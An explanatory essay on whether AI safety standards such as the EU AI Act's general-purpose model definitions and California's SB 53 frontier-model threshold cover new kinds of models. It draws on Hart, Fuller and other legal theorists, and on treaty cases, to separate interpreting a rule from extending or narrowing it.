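# Interpreting AI safety standards without extending them to new kinds of model

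## Open-textured safety standards and who interprets them

AI safety standards are the laws, technical standards and company policies that set out what AI developers must do to keep their models from causing serious harm. They use general terms, such as "general-purpose AI model" or "systemic risk", and other people later have to decide whether those terms cover a model that nobody had in mind when the standard was written. Interpretation means working out what an adopted rule already requires, while modification means changing what it requires or whom it binds, which takes the authority to make rules. An interpreter can also change a rule while claiming only to read it, either by applying it to a class of models it did not cover (a silent extension) or by excluding a class it did cover (a silent narrowing).

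The EU AI Act's *Article 3*, which defines the law's terms, suggests that a rule written for marketed models does not bind a developer that trains a large language model and uses it only in-house, to write software and run experiments. It defines placing on the market as first supplying a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free, and its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Act's *Recital 97*, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, complicates this reading by stating that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties. It also exempts a company's own model when it is used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for third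 parties and do not affect people's rights. How these passages fit together remains in dispute.

### Open texture

Better drafting would reduce this kind of doubt but not end it. Philosophers call the underlying feature of language open texture, a term from Friedrich Waismann's *Verifiability* (1945, reprinted in 1968). Waismann imagined someone who reports that there is a cat next door, having seen it, patted it and made it purr. If the creature later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, should this person call it a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties? Past use of the word "cat" does not settle the matter. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, define a term P as having open texture if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established use of P nor the facts of the world determine whether P holds of *a*.

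Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" and "pink" are vague because people use them inconsistently, and a more exact rule fixes that. In Shapiro and Roberts' example, people can agree to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. People use "gold" consistently, but a chemist might one day find a substance that passes every test for gold and also emits a new kind of radiation, and the definition would then need changing. No exact rule guards against this, because the drafter does not know what kind of doubt will arise.

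Shapiro and Roberts observe that a word often becomes hard to apply because an assumption behind its normal use fails. "Mother" was easy to apply while the same woman normally produced the ovum, carried the child and reared it. AI rules also rely on such assumptions, for instance that a company that trains a powerful model will sell it, or that the computation spent on training is a fair guide to what the model can do.

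A later article, *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, objects that Waismann did not satisfactorily separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. The distinction matters to a regulator because testing can only resolve doubt about what a model can do. If its abilities are known and it is still unclear whether the rule covers it, someone has to decide how to read the rule.

The standard legal example comes from the philosopher H. L. A. Hart's *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). A rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general word must have a core of settled meaning, or people could not use it to communicate. Around the core lies a "penumbra" of cases that share some features with the standard one and lack others.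 Logic alone cannot settle these cases, so somebody has to take responsibility for deciding them. Lon Fuller replied that a rule's language never determines an outcome by itself. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) examines their exchange. A large language model on sale across Europe lies in the core of "general-purpose AI model". The in-house model lies in the penumbra because it has the same training and abilities but is not sold.

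### Why drafters choose general terms, and the price

Hart returned to the park example in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law* (1961) to explain why nobody should want a rule that decides every case in advance. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not fully settled their own aims. A council that bans vehicles has chosen quiet over cars, but it has not decided whether quiet should also outweigh a child's use of an electric toy car, because the question never came up. If it fixed the meaning of "vehicle" for all time, it would settle that question "in the dark". Rules of interpretation reduce the uncertainty but cannot remove it, since they also consist of general words.

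The case for general terms is strong when a technology changes within months, and the AI Act uses them. The European Commission describes the Act as specifying the results required and leaving the technical solutions to industry standards and codes of practice, which can adapt to new solutions.

Open-textured terms leave people uncertain about what the law covers, and in one instance the EU's own legislature judged that uncertainty too great. AI systems can count as "high-risk", with heavy duties, when they act as a safety component of a product. In July 2026 the Parliament and the Council amended the definition of that term through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Their stated reason was that providers could not tell from the old definition whether their systems qualified, and that the unclear wording risked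 extending the high-risk class further than the Act's approach justified. A component now fulfils a safety function only where its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, which excludes features that serve only convenience or performance. But a second branch of the definition covers any component whose failure endangers people or property, so a convenience feature that fails dangerously is still a hard case.

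### Three kinds of standard

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The article mentions training on large amounts of data by self-supervision (a method in which the model learns to predict parts of the data from other parts), but the word "including" makes this only an example, so a model trained in some other way is not excluded on that ground alone. The article does not specify how much generality is "significant" or how many tasks make a "wide range". The Commission's guidelines use training compute of 10^23 operations as an indicative criterion, which is easy to check but which other evidence can override.

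General-purpose models with systemic risk are subject to heavier duties. Under Article 51, in the consolidated text of July 2026 on Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* page, a model belongs in this class if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that it does. Article 3 defines high-impact capabilities by reference to those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The level that a model must match therefore rises as the leading models improve, even if the text is not amended.

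The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. The European Commission says a provider can ask it to set this presumption aside for a model that is not among the most advanced. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can update the threshold.

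California's SB 53, a 2025 state law on frontier AI, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained model that can serve many purposes) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to be a systemic-risk model in the EU but is not a frontier model in California. Under California's definition, a developer cannot exempt a model above the threshold by arguing that it is weak. The definition also explicitly counts integer operations, whereas Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines a floating-point operation as one that involves floating-point numbers. A developer that did much of its training in integer arithmetic could therefore question whether that training counts toward the EU threshold.

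A developer's capability threshold is a line in the company's own safety framework based on what a model can do, not on a count of operations. For example, a company might promise stronger safeguards once a model could give substantial help to a novice trying to make a biological weapon. Of these tests, this one measures the danger most directly, but it is also the hardest to check, because the result depends mostly on how "substantial" and "novice" are interpreted and the evidence comes from experiments the company designs.

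| Standard | Test | Who applies it officially | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: general-purpose AI model | Generality and range of tasks | European Commission | Court of Justice of the EU |
| AI Act: systemic risk | Capabilities, with a presumption above 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | Court of Justice of the EU |
| SB 53: frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | California's Attorney General | Courts |
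| Capability threshold | A described dangerous ability | The developer | The developer, unless a law or contract binds it |

An exact number removes vagueness, in Waismann's sense, but not open texture, because everyone may agree on the number and still disagree about what to count.

### The interpretive bodies and their powers

The developer is the first to interpret any of these rules. Hart's account of law depends on people applying rules to themselves without asking an official, and a company has to decide whether it is the provider of a general-purpose AI model long before a regulator examines the question. The company is usually also the final interpreter of its own capability thresholds, although under SB 53 the largest developers can face penalties for not following the frameworks they publish.

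In the EU, the Commission is next to interpret the rules for general-purpose models. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, explains that the Commission alone supervises and enforces these rules, through its AI Office, while national authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems. As of March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 member states. A European AI Board, a scientific panel and an advisory forum give advice but cannot decide what the Act means.

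The force of a Commission statement depends on its form. Marcelin calls guidelines and codes of practice soft instruments. On its *AI Act* page, the Commission describes its guidelines on prohibited practices as "legal explanations and practical examples". Such a text shows how the enforcer expects to act, which is reason enough for most companies to follow it, but it cannot add a duty to the Act. A decision to designate a particular model changes the legal position of its provider. A delegated act, by which the Commission amends non-essential parts of a law under a power from the legislature, can change the 10^25 threshold for everyone. Because the Commission can openly change who bears the heavier duties, it has less excuse for doing so through a guideline.

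The Court of Justice of the EU is the final interpreter of the AI Act. National courts can refer questions of interpretation to it, and companies can ask the EU courts to annul a Commission decision addressed to them. In the United States, agencies issue rules and guidance under the statutes they administer. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024), however, federal judges interpret ambiguous statutes themselves and need not accept an agency's reading merely because it is reasonable. California's Attorney General enforces SB 53 by suing, so a court would decide a dispute over the meaning of "frontier model".

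Treaties often set up a meeting of the parties or an expert committee. If all the parties agree on how to read a term, their agreement carries significant weight in later interpretation. An expert committee's view is generally only as persuasive as its reasoning, unless the treaty gives it more authority.

Standards committees write voluntary texts, but these can shape what compliance with the AI Act looks like. In 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI systems. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, and the Commission calls such standards "decisive for legal certainty". The committees missed their August 2025 deadline, and the Commission gave the delay as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. However, the committees cannot decide which models or systems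 the Act covers.

### The model classes in question

Models that a developer keeps in-house may be as capable as any on sale, or more so. Many of the AI Act's duties do not yet apply to them, because release triggers those duties.

Agents raise a different difficulty because the AI Act has separate duties for models and for systems, and an agent is a model together with software that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps. The Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model". *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found the boundary between the two unclear throughout. It proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system is the model plus further components, including an interface for inputs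 and outputs. Under that definition an agent is a system, and giving it powerful new tools does not change the model, even if the tools are what make the agent dangerous. The distinction can also decide who is responsible for harm. In the Chinese AlienChat case, which the paper discusses, a court convicted the developers of a chat application of producing obscene material. It held them at fault, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components of the application had drawn out the behaviour.

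When a model is modified, interpreters must decide whether the change has produced a new model and, if so, whose model it is. A second company may fine-tune an existing model (train it further on new data) at a small fraction of the original cost. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model can acquire much of the large one's ability. Whether the small model exceeds a standard's compute threshold may depend on whether the computation used for the large model counts towards the small model's total.

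Finally, some models can solve harder problems when given more computing time to work on them, without further training. A threshold based on training compute does not account for this gain, however large, but one based on capability can if testers give the model as much time as users will.

### What is at stake

A developer ought to be able to learn its duties before it breaks them. Hart described two ways the law handles matters too varied for a fixed rule. A legislature can set a general standard, have a rule-making body specify the details, and withhold penalties until that body has done so. Or it can require whatever is "reasonable" and leave the courts to decide afterwards who fell short, as with careless driving. People accept the second method where they know roughly, from common experience, what care involves. Developers have little such experience when a regulator first applies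 an old term to distilled models, so a regulator that extends the term without saying so can penalise them for missing a requirement that even a careful reader would not have found.

A regulator that gives perfect notice of an interpretation may still lack the authority to adopt it. Suppose it announces a year ahead that it will treat every in-house model as marketed. Nobody would be surprised, but if the Act does not cover those models, the regulator would still have taken a decision that belongs to the legislature. The amendment of "safety component" was made properly, because those with the power to change the text did so in public and gave their reasons.

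Reading the definition too narrowly also harms people. The systemic-risk duties require providers to evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. If an interpreter limits the definition to the kinds of model on sale in 2024, these duties don't apply to a dangerous model of a newer kind, and the people exposed to it lose a protection that the legislature had already given them. Such a reading would modify the definition too, because the drafters put the familiar training method after the word "including", as an example and not a condition.

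## The difference between interpreting a rule and changing it

A rule such as the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model sets conditions, and its duties apply to whatever meets all of them. Some things clearly meet a given condition, and some clearly fail it. Others fall in what Hart called the penumbra, where competent readers could disagree about whether the condition is met. An interpreter who faces a new kind of model can do four things with these conditions.

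The simplest kind of interpretation is applying the rule to a new instance. The interpreter recognises that the new thing clearly meets every condition, even if nothing like it existed when the drafters wrote the text. An interpreter can also make a vague term more precise by deciding whether a condition covers some borderline cases. For example, people who agree on a height at which a man counts as tall classify the men of middling height without reclassifying those who are obviously tall or obviously short.

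Extending a rule means applying it to something that clearly fails one of its conditions. The interpreter may drop that condition or stretch its wording to fit. Narrowing a rule means exempting something that clearly meets every condition, usually by adding a condition that is not in the text.

Suppose an attendant enforces Hart's ban on vehicles in the park. If he turns away a new make of electric car, he only applies the ban. If he announces that scooters count as vehicles when they can exceed 20 kilometres an hour, he makes it more precise. If he sends away a man with a loud radio because the council wanted quiet, he extends the ban, since no reading of "vehicle" includes a radio. If he lets in a van because it belongs to a popular baker, he narrows it. There may be good reasons to keep out the radio or admit the van, but acting on them is the council's job.

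### Meaning and coverage

People confuse applying a rule with extending it because, either way, the rule covers something it did not cover last year. A general term has a meaning, roughly the conditions that competent speakers go by, and a coverage, the set of things that meet those conditions at a given time. Rudolf Carnap's *Meaning and Necessity* (1947) calls these intension and extension, though "extension" in this sense is unrelated to extending a rule. The coverage can grow while the meaning stays fixed. "Resident of Lyon aged 18 or over" covers new people every day, as residents turn 18 and adults move to the city, without anyone amending the rule that uses the term.

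The distinction does not settle every case. Some American states drew jurors from the people eligible to vote, under laws passed when only men could vote. After women gained the vote, Pennsylvania's highest court let them serve in 1921, while the courts of Illinois (1926) and Massachusetts (1931) refused. The judges all knew who could vote, but they disagreed about whether the legislature had meant anyone eligible when jurors were chosen or only those eligible when the law was passed.

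The AI Act's test for high-impact capabilities avoids this doubt by expressly tracking the most advanced models. A model that matched those in 2024 may therefore no longer meet the test two years later, even if the text has not changed.

### The basic argument

An official who says that an old rule covers a new kind of model, and that saying so changes nothing, relies on a short argument:

1. The text fixes the conditions under which the duty applies.
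2. The new model meets those conditions.
3. So the duty already applies to the model, and confirming this does not change the rule.

The model's provider has a new duty because its situation changed, while the rule stayed the same. Similarly, someone who opens a restaurant comes under the hygiene rules without any change to those rules. This answers an objection the provider might raise, that changing whom a rule binds counts as modifying it. If the argument has a weakness, it lies in the premises or in an unstated assumption in the step to the conclusion.

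### Whether the words fix the conditions

In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) attacked Hart's idea of a core of standard instances. Schauer (2008) explains in *Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller probably had little objection to Hart's penumbra of debatable cases. Fuller rejected the idea that language alone determines the core.

Fuller first objected that interpreters seldom puzzle over a single word. They have to make sense of a sentence, a paragraph or a page, and a paragraph has no standard instance. He then argued that some cases look easy because the reader has consulted the rule's purpose without noticing. Nobody asks whether the park ban treats Fords differently from Cadillacs, because a noisy car would defeat the ban's purpose whether the council wanted quiet or safety. To illustrate, Fuller imagined residents who want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working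 order, on a pedestal in the park. Their opponents think it an eyesore and invoke the ban on vehicles. Fuller asked whether the truck falls in the core or the penumbra.

Fuller's other example is a stronger objection to Hart. A law imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. The police arrest a passenger who nodded off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train, and a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. Only the passenger slept, but Fuller asked whether a judge would be unfaithful to the law if he freed the passenger and fined the other man. Fuller plainly thought not, since the judge could read "sleep" as spreading oneself out to spend the night.

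Freeing the passenger is easier to justify than fining the other man. Freeing the passenger narrows the ordinary meaning of "sleep" and harms no one. Fining the other man punishes him for something that no ordinary speaker calls sleeping, and a careful reader of the law would have had no warning. A defender of Hart can also accept much of what Fuller noticed. Hart needed to claim only that judges can sometimes apply a rule on its meaning alone, and that claim holds even if the rule's purpose would usually lead to the same result.

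Hart also criticized judges who ignore a rule's purpose. He described one who pictures an ordinary car, picks out three of its features (it runs on land, carries a person and propels itself) and treats them as the conditions for "vehicle" in every context. This judge must ban an electric toy car from the park and admit a bicycle, whatever the consequences. An AI regulator makes the same mistake if it pictures a 2024 chatbot and treats its design as the definition of "model".

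Purpose also has limits as a guide. Easterbrook is a federal appeals judge who holds that the enacted text is itself the law. In *The Absence of Method in Statutory Interpretation* (2017), he says all the justices of the US Supreme Court agree that a purpose gives only a direction, and that what matters is how far the legislators wanted to go. *Regulating AI for safety* is a direction, and taken alone it would justify covering any model that anyone thinks unsafe. *The Limits of Textualism*, a law-review article about a pension case, reports that Easterbrook calls this move "switching from rules to results".

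A reader can also use a rule's purpose more modestly, to choose among meanings its words already allow. A Tennessee statute required railway engineers who found an animal on the tracks to sound the whistle, brake and do everything possible to stop. "Animal" plainly covered cows and horses, but in a zoologist's sense it would also cover a beetle. *The Mischief Rule* (Bray, 2021) defends the old practice of reading a statute in light of the problem that prompted it, partly because this gives readers a way to limit a general word that could otherwise extend indefinitely. Here the purpose helps a reader choose which sense of "animal" applies, but it would not justify requiring the engineer to stop for a parcel.

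Readers who keep strictly to the text can still disagree about which conditions it sets. Easterbrook discusses *Lockhart v. United States* (2016), a case about a ten-year minimum sentence for people with certain earlier convictions. The statute listed "aggravated sexual abuse, sexual abuse, or abusive sexual conduct involving a minor", and the Court had to decide whether "involving a minor" limited the whole list or only its final item. The majority and the dissent accepted the same rules of grammar but reached different conclusions, and Easterbrook would not call either side wrong.

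Some conditions on a rule do not appear in its text. Easterbrook imagines a law under which anyone who intentionally kills must be put to death. Every reader understands that a police officer may not shoot a murderer in the street under this law, and that a defendant can still plead self-defence. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court interpreted a list of six kinds of loss for which an offender must compensate a victim. The requirement that the loss be a "proximate result" of the offence appeared only in the sixth, but the Court applied it to all six by five votes to four. Easterbrook's explanation is that the law of damages normally requires causation unless the legislature removes the requirement.

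A rule's text and the background law that its drafters took for granted together determine the rule's conditions. Interpreters can abuse this, since anyone who wants to narrow a rule can claim to have found an unwritten condition. The claim is credible if the condition applies across the whole legal system, as causation and self-defence do, but weak if someone proposes it only to suit the case at hand.

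### Whether the new thing meets them before anyone decides

Legal reasoning can look like deduction, in which a conclusion follows from a rule and a classification of the facts. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026), which proposes software for checking legal arguments, takes this scheme from the German legal theorist Robert Alexy. The deduction is sound, but someone has to supply the classification as a premise.

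Andrei Marmor argues in *Interpretation and Legal Theory* (1992) that applying a rule in a clear case requires no interpretation. He relies on an argument of Wittgenstein's. If people had to interpret every rule before following it, they would also have to interpret the interpretation, since it too consists of words, and they could never start. So there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation of it. An attendant who enforces a ban on vehicles by turning away a car has understood the word "vehicle", and needs to interpret it only when that understanding doesn't settle the case. If Marmor is right, a model that clearly meets a definition did so before any official looked at its file.

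In the margin, however, existing law on Hart's view limits the official's choice but does not determine it, so the premise that the new model meets the conditions becomes true only when the official decides that it does. An official who defends such a decision with the basic argument assumes what the decision was supposed to settle.

Hart described something between recognition and choice. He observed that no legal system confines its rules to the cases lawmakers had in mind, and that including an unforeseen case sometimes strikes everyone as a natural elaboration of the rule. He took an example from Fuller, who had it from Wittgenstein. A person is asked to show the children a game and teaches them to gamble with dice. Whoever asked can honestly say they didn't mean that kind of game, although dice had never crossed their mind. Hart accepted that "legislation" would be the wrong word for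 cases like this, but he thought them rare in law, where several alternatives usually have nearly equal appeal. A regulator that calls its decision the only natural reading is claiming to have met one of these rare cases, and should be able to explain why the alternatives are worse.

In *Law's Empire* (1986), Ronald Dworkin argued that judges find out what the law is by looking for the principles that best fit and justify the community's legal practice. He held that they do this even in easy cases, where the answer comes too quickly for them to notice. If he is right, there is no sharp line between applying a rule and making it more precise, because every classification depends on some view of what the law is for.

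Dworkin's theory still distinguishes interpreting a rule from changing it. He compared judges to novelists who each write one chapter of the same book. Each has some freedom, but must continue the story so far. Similarly, a reading that fits too little of the statute and the earlier decisions invents a new rule. Under his theory, though, the difference is harder to check. A developer can compare a decision with a list of conditions, but it can hardly predict which principles an official will think best justify the AI Act as a whole.

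Joseph Raz, in *Between Authority and Interpretation* (2009), held that an interpretation can be faithful to its original and still bring something new, as when a pianist plays a familiar sonata in a way that nobody has heard before. So a new reading of a rule does not necessarily change it. However, a decision may change a rule even if it is called an interpretation. A pianist who chooses a surprising tempo is still interpreting the sonata, but leaving out the slow movement would change it.

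Lawrence Solum's *The Interpretation-Construction Distinction* (2010) separates two steps in applying a legal text. "Interpretation", in his narrow sense, finds the text's linguistic meaning, and "construction" gives that meaning legal effect. Where the meaning is vague, more study of the language will not produce an answer, and the decision-maker has entered what Solum calls the construction zone. Barclay (2025) applies the same distinction to American constitutional law, arguing that judges' claim to democratic backing weakens as the legal effect departs further from what the text communicates. Law & Liberty's *The Judiciary Should Interpret, Not Construct, the Constitution* argues that American judges may strike down legislation only when the Constitution's meaning is clear, and must leave construction to others.

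An AI regulator cannot entirely avoid the construction zone, where the text of a rule does not settle how it applies. It has to decide whether to enforce the rule against a borderline model, and declining to enforce is also a decision. But it can report what it found in the text separately from what it chose, so that a court or a developer can challenge the choice without disputing the meaning of every word.

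### Whether the rule deals with the matter at all

In *Statutes' Domains* (1983), Easterbrook asked when a court should construe a statute at all, and when it should hold that the statute does not apply. A court that construes a statute treats it as governing the dispute, while a court that finds it inapplicable turns to whatever other law there is. *Statutes’ Domains and Judges’ Prerogatives*, a later commentary, concedes that the question can look unimportant, since the party relying on the statute may lose either way. In 2017 Easterbrook restated his advice to turn to other law, saying that when a text's meaning runs out, judges should stop relying on it and not invent things in its name.

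Easterbrook's 1983 article also proposed a strict rule that courts should apply a statute only to cases its framers anticipated and resolved, unless it plainly gives courts the power to develop the law in its field. He sees most legislation as a compromise, so a court that extends it gives one side something it failed to win. *Judges as Honest Agents* (Easterbrook, 2013) adds that unelected judges cannot be freer to depart from a statute than the elected officials it binds.

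If the AI Act worked this way, almost every new kind of model would fall outside it until the legislature acted again. The reasoning is persuasive for some rules. For example, a law that required 1987 airbag technology would not come to require better airbags just because its supporters cared about safety. But a legislature can bargain for a general term, and that generality is then part of the compromise. The AI Act's drafters did this by defining a class of models by what the models can do. A regulator that refuses to apply this definition to an unforeseen model deprives the side that won the general wording of part of what it bargained for.

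Easterbrook's question is worth asking first, even for someone who rejects his answer, because an interpreter doesn't need to argue over the word "significant" if the thing in question is not an AI model.

### Whether every decision in the margin makes law

A serious objection to the distinction between interpreting a rule and changing it is that an interpretation can look just like an amendment to the companies it affects. Before an official decides that a borderline model falls under a definition, the model's provider can reasonably believe that it has no duties. After the decision, it has them, and so does every company with a similar model. Hart himself conceded that most interpretation is better described as choice, or even as "judicial legislation", than as discovery. John Austin, the nineteenth-century jurist he was defending, could not see how society would have managed if judges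 had not legislated.

One can accept all of this and still distinguish interpreting a rule from changing it. As Hart put it, even if there are borderlines, "there must first be lines". A decision that makes a term more precise doesn't change how the rule applies to clear cases, and it leaves every condition in force. The attendant's speed limit for scooters settles a question that the council left open. But admitting the baker's van contradicts the ban, and turning away the radio makes the word "vehicle" pointless.

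Heydari and Leowald summarise the philosopher John Horty's theory of how decisions in the margin bind later ones. Suppose a court has held that a moped is a vehicle because its motor makes it fast enough to endanger pedestrians, and has ranked this reason above the fact that people ride mopeds for fun. A motorised scooter that is just as dangerous must then count as a vehicle too. A child's tricycle cannot, because the only reason that applies to it is recreation. No court has yet weighed an ambulance's emergency function, so a court may decide that case either way, and each such decision adds to the ranking of reasons and narrows the margin.

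Horty's theory relies only on the ranking of reasons, without a settled core of meaning, which suits a field with many precedents. The Commission has enforced the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models only since August 2026 and has had little time to build up such a ranking, so for now interpreters have to rely mostly on the wording of the definition.

The reply to the objection does not remove every danger, because a series of small decisions can still extend a rule far beyond its text. If a moped counts as a vehicle, then perhaps so does a scooter, then an electric bicycle, then an ordinary bicycle, until the attendant is turning away a toddler's balance bike that nobody would have called a vehicle at the start. Austin noted that judges most often made new rules by analogy with existing ones, and each step in such a series is an analogy. Comparing every decision with the adopted text,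 as well as with the previous decision, protects against this. People can also disagree about where the margin ends, and an official who wants to extend a rule has a motive to describe a case that clearly falls outside it as doubtful.

Finally, a decision can stay within the margin and still come from an official who had no power to bind anyone by it.

### One definition, three models

The conditions of Article 3(63) that matter most here are that the product is an AI model, has "significant generality" and performs a wide range of tasks competently. In each of the following cases, the developer is assumed to sell the product in Europe.

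Suppose first that a company builds a text model that doesn't use the transformer, the design behind most large language models, and that it writes, translates, summarises and programs as well as its rivals. The definition sets no condition on architecture, so covering this model applies the rule as written. A regulator that exempted it because the drafters knew only transformers would narrow the definition by adding a condition, much like Hart's judge with his mental picture of a car. If the model attempted all these tasks but did most of them badly, the regulator would have to decide what "competently" requires, and a published minimum standard would make that term more precise. If the company also sold a small version that only translates between French and German, covering that version because it shares the new architecture would extend the definition, since the small version lacks generality.

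A protein model raises more doubt. Trained on amino acid sequences, it can predict a protein's shape, propose new proteins and estimate the effect of a mutation. Biochemists see these as distinct tasks, but most other people see them as one subject, and it is unclear from the words "significant generality" which view counts. A regulator that decides whether tasks within a single science are enough makes the term more precise, whichever way it decides. It should then expect to apply the same test to models for chemistry or weather.

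The regulator would go beyond the text if it covered a model that only predicts protein shapes because someone might use it to design a toxin. The fear may be justified, but danger is not a condition of this definition, and covering the model would mean dropping the condition of generality. It would also be wrong to exempt every model trained on protein data. If one of them also converses, writes software and drafts reports as well as a leading chatbot, it clearly meets the definition, and its training on biology is no reason to exempt it.

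The agent consists of a covered model, a web browser, a program for running code and a store of notes from earlier tasks. Under Recital 97, the duties for general-purpose models should continue to apply when a model forms part of a system. Holding the model's provider to those duties therefore applies the existing rule, and a provider who claimed that they ended once the model became part of the agent would be asking to narrow it.

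Treating the entire agent as a general-purpose AI model, so that the company that assembled it owes a model provider's duties, would extend the definition. The agent is general enough, probably more so than the model alone, but the browser and the stored notes are not parts of an AI model in any ordinary sense. The Act also has a separate term, "general-purpose AI system", for a system built on a general-purpose model.

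The Act does not define "AI model", which leaves some room for interpretation. For example, the assembler may have trained a small neural network to choose which tool the agent uses next. The Act does not make clear whether that network is part of the covered model, a second model, or just another component of the system. The boundary that Sun and colleagues propose would exclude the browser, but it would not by itself determine whether two networks that work together are one model or two. A regulator that answered that question would be making the term more precise.

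## When a general term covers things its drafters did not know

Courts were deciding whether old words cover new things long before anyone wrote rules about AI. Lawyers use the term "evolutive interpretation" for reading a general term by its present meaning, or applying it to the things it describes today rather than those known when the rule was adopted. Some of these decisions only apply a rule, while others nearly rewrite it. The best-known ones concern treaties and environmental laws, which often stay in force for decades without amendment.

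### Generic words in lasting treaties

The San Juan River runs along part of the border between Nicaragua and Costa Rica. An 1858 treaty gave Nicaragua sovereignty over the water and gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate it "con objetos de comercio". Costa Rican boats later began carrying tourists, and Nicaragua argued that the treaty did not allow this. The dispute led to the International Court of Justice's *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), the leading judgment on evolving treaty terms.

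The Court first had to decide what the phrase meant in any period. Nicaragua translated it as "with articles of trade", which would limit the right to boats carrying goods. Costa Rica translated it as "for the purposes of commerce". The Court preferred Costa Rica's version, mainly because the sentence continues "whether with Nicaragua or with the interior of Costa Rica", which does not follow naturally from "articles of trade".

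Nicaragua also argued that in 1858 "comercio" meant buying and selling goods and did not include services such as carrying passengers. The Court agreed that a treaty means what its parties jointly intended when they made it, and it had kept to original meanings in some earlier cases. But parties can intend a word's meaning to change. The Court presumes they did if the term is generic, so that they must have known its meaning was likely to evolve, and the treaty runs for a very long period or has no end date. "Comercio" names a class of activity, and the 1858 treaty is perpetual. The Court therefore applied the word's present meaning, even if it had once covered only goods.

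The Court inferred what the negotiators knew from the kind of word they chose, and cited no record of their discussing it. Two judges reached the same result with firmer evidence. They relied on the two states' conduct, as Nolte (2013) notes in *First report on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice*, a study for the UN's International Law Commission. Costa Ricans had run tourist trips for at least a decade, and Nicaragua had never protested.

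The Court also limited what counts as commerce. Costa Rica wanted the word to include any dealings between people, even without profit. The Court refused, because almost every trip on the river would then qualify and the words "for the purposes of commerce" would have virtually no effect. Carrying passengers counts only if the carrier is paid more than a token price, and police boats are generally excluded. Villagers who take their children to school by boat are not engaged in commerce either, but the Court held that they may use the river. It reasoned that when the states drew the border along the bank, they could not have meant to cut off people who depended on the river. The Court based this right on the treaty as a whole, so it did not have to broaden the meaning of "commerce".

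A trade dispute in the 1990s raised a similar question. The United States restricted imports of shrimp from countries that did not require their trawlers to protect sea turtles, and India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, drafted in 1947, allows measures to conserve "exhaustible natural resources". Three of the complainants argued that this meant resources that run out with use, such as minerals, and not animals, which reproduce. They added that if every natural resource counted as exhaustible, the word would be superfluous.

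In *US–Shrimp* (1998), the WTO's highest tribunal, the Appellate Body, rejected these arguments. It observed that a species can reproduce and still die out, often because of human activity. It held that interpreters must read words written fifty years earlier in the light of present concern for the environment, which WTO members had recorded in the preamble to their 1994 agreement. It called "natural resources" a generic term, "by definition, evolutionary", and noted that several modern treaties used the term for living things.

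The first of these reasons would have been enough. Sea turtles were already capable of dying out in 1947, so "exhaustible" did not need a new meaning to cover them. The word continued to limit the exception, because the Appellate Body checked separately that the turtles were exhaustible, relying on a treaty that listed them as threatened with extinction. The United States still lost. A measure that falls within the exception must also avoid arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries, and the Appellate Body found that the United States had applied its measure in a way that failed this test.

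The parties to the North American Free Trade Agreement (1992) had settled the same question in writing. Article 2101, reproduced by the Jean Monnet Program, records that they understood the exception to cover "living and non-living" resources. WTO members left the exception unchanged in 1994 and added no such statement. They may not have wanted the wider reading, or they may have thought the words already allowed it.

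The next case, *China–Publications* (2009), concerned a much newer text. When China joined the WTO in 2001, it agreed to open "sound recording distribution services" to foreign companies, but it barred foreign-invested companies from distributing music electronically. IELP Blog's *Technological Change and the Timing of GATS Schedules* (2009) explains that the parties disagreed about whether the commitment extended beyond physical media such as CDs.

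The WTO Appellate Body ruled that it did. A "sound recording" can mean the recorded content, however it reaches the listener, and the WTO's services agreement itself refers to distributing services, which have no physical form. The Appellate Body thought the words would have had the same meaning in 2001. It also found them generic enough that "what they apply to may change over time", in a treaty with no end date. In Carnap's terms, the words' coverage could grow while their meaning stayed fixed. It also reasoned that countries make their commitments at different times, so tying the meaning of each commitment to its date could give identical words different meanings for different countries.

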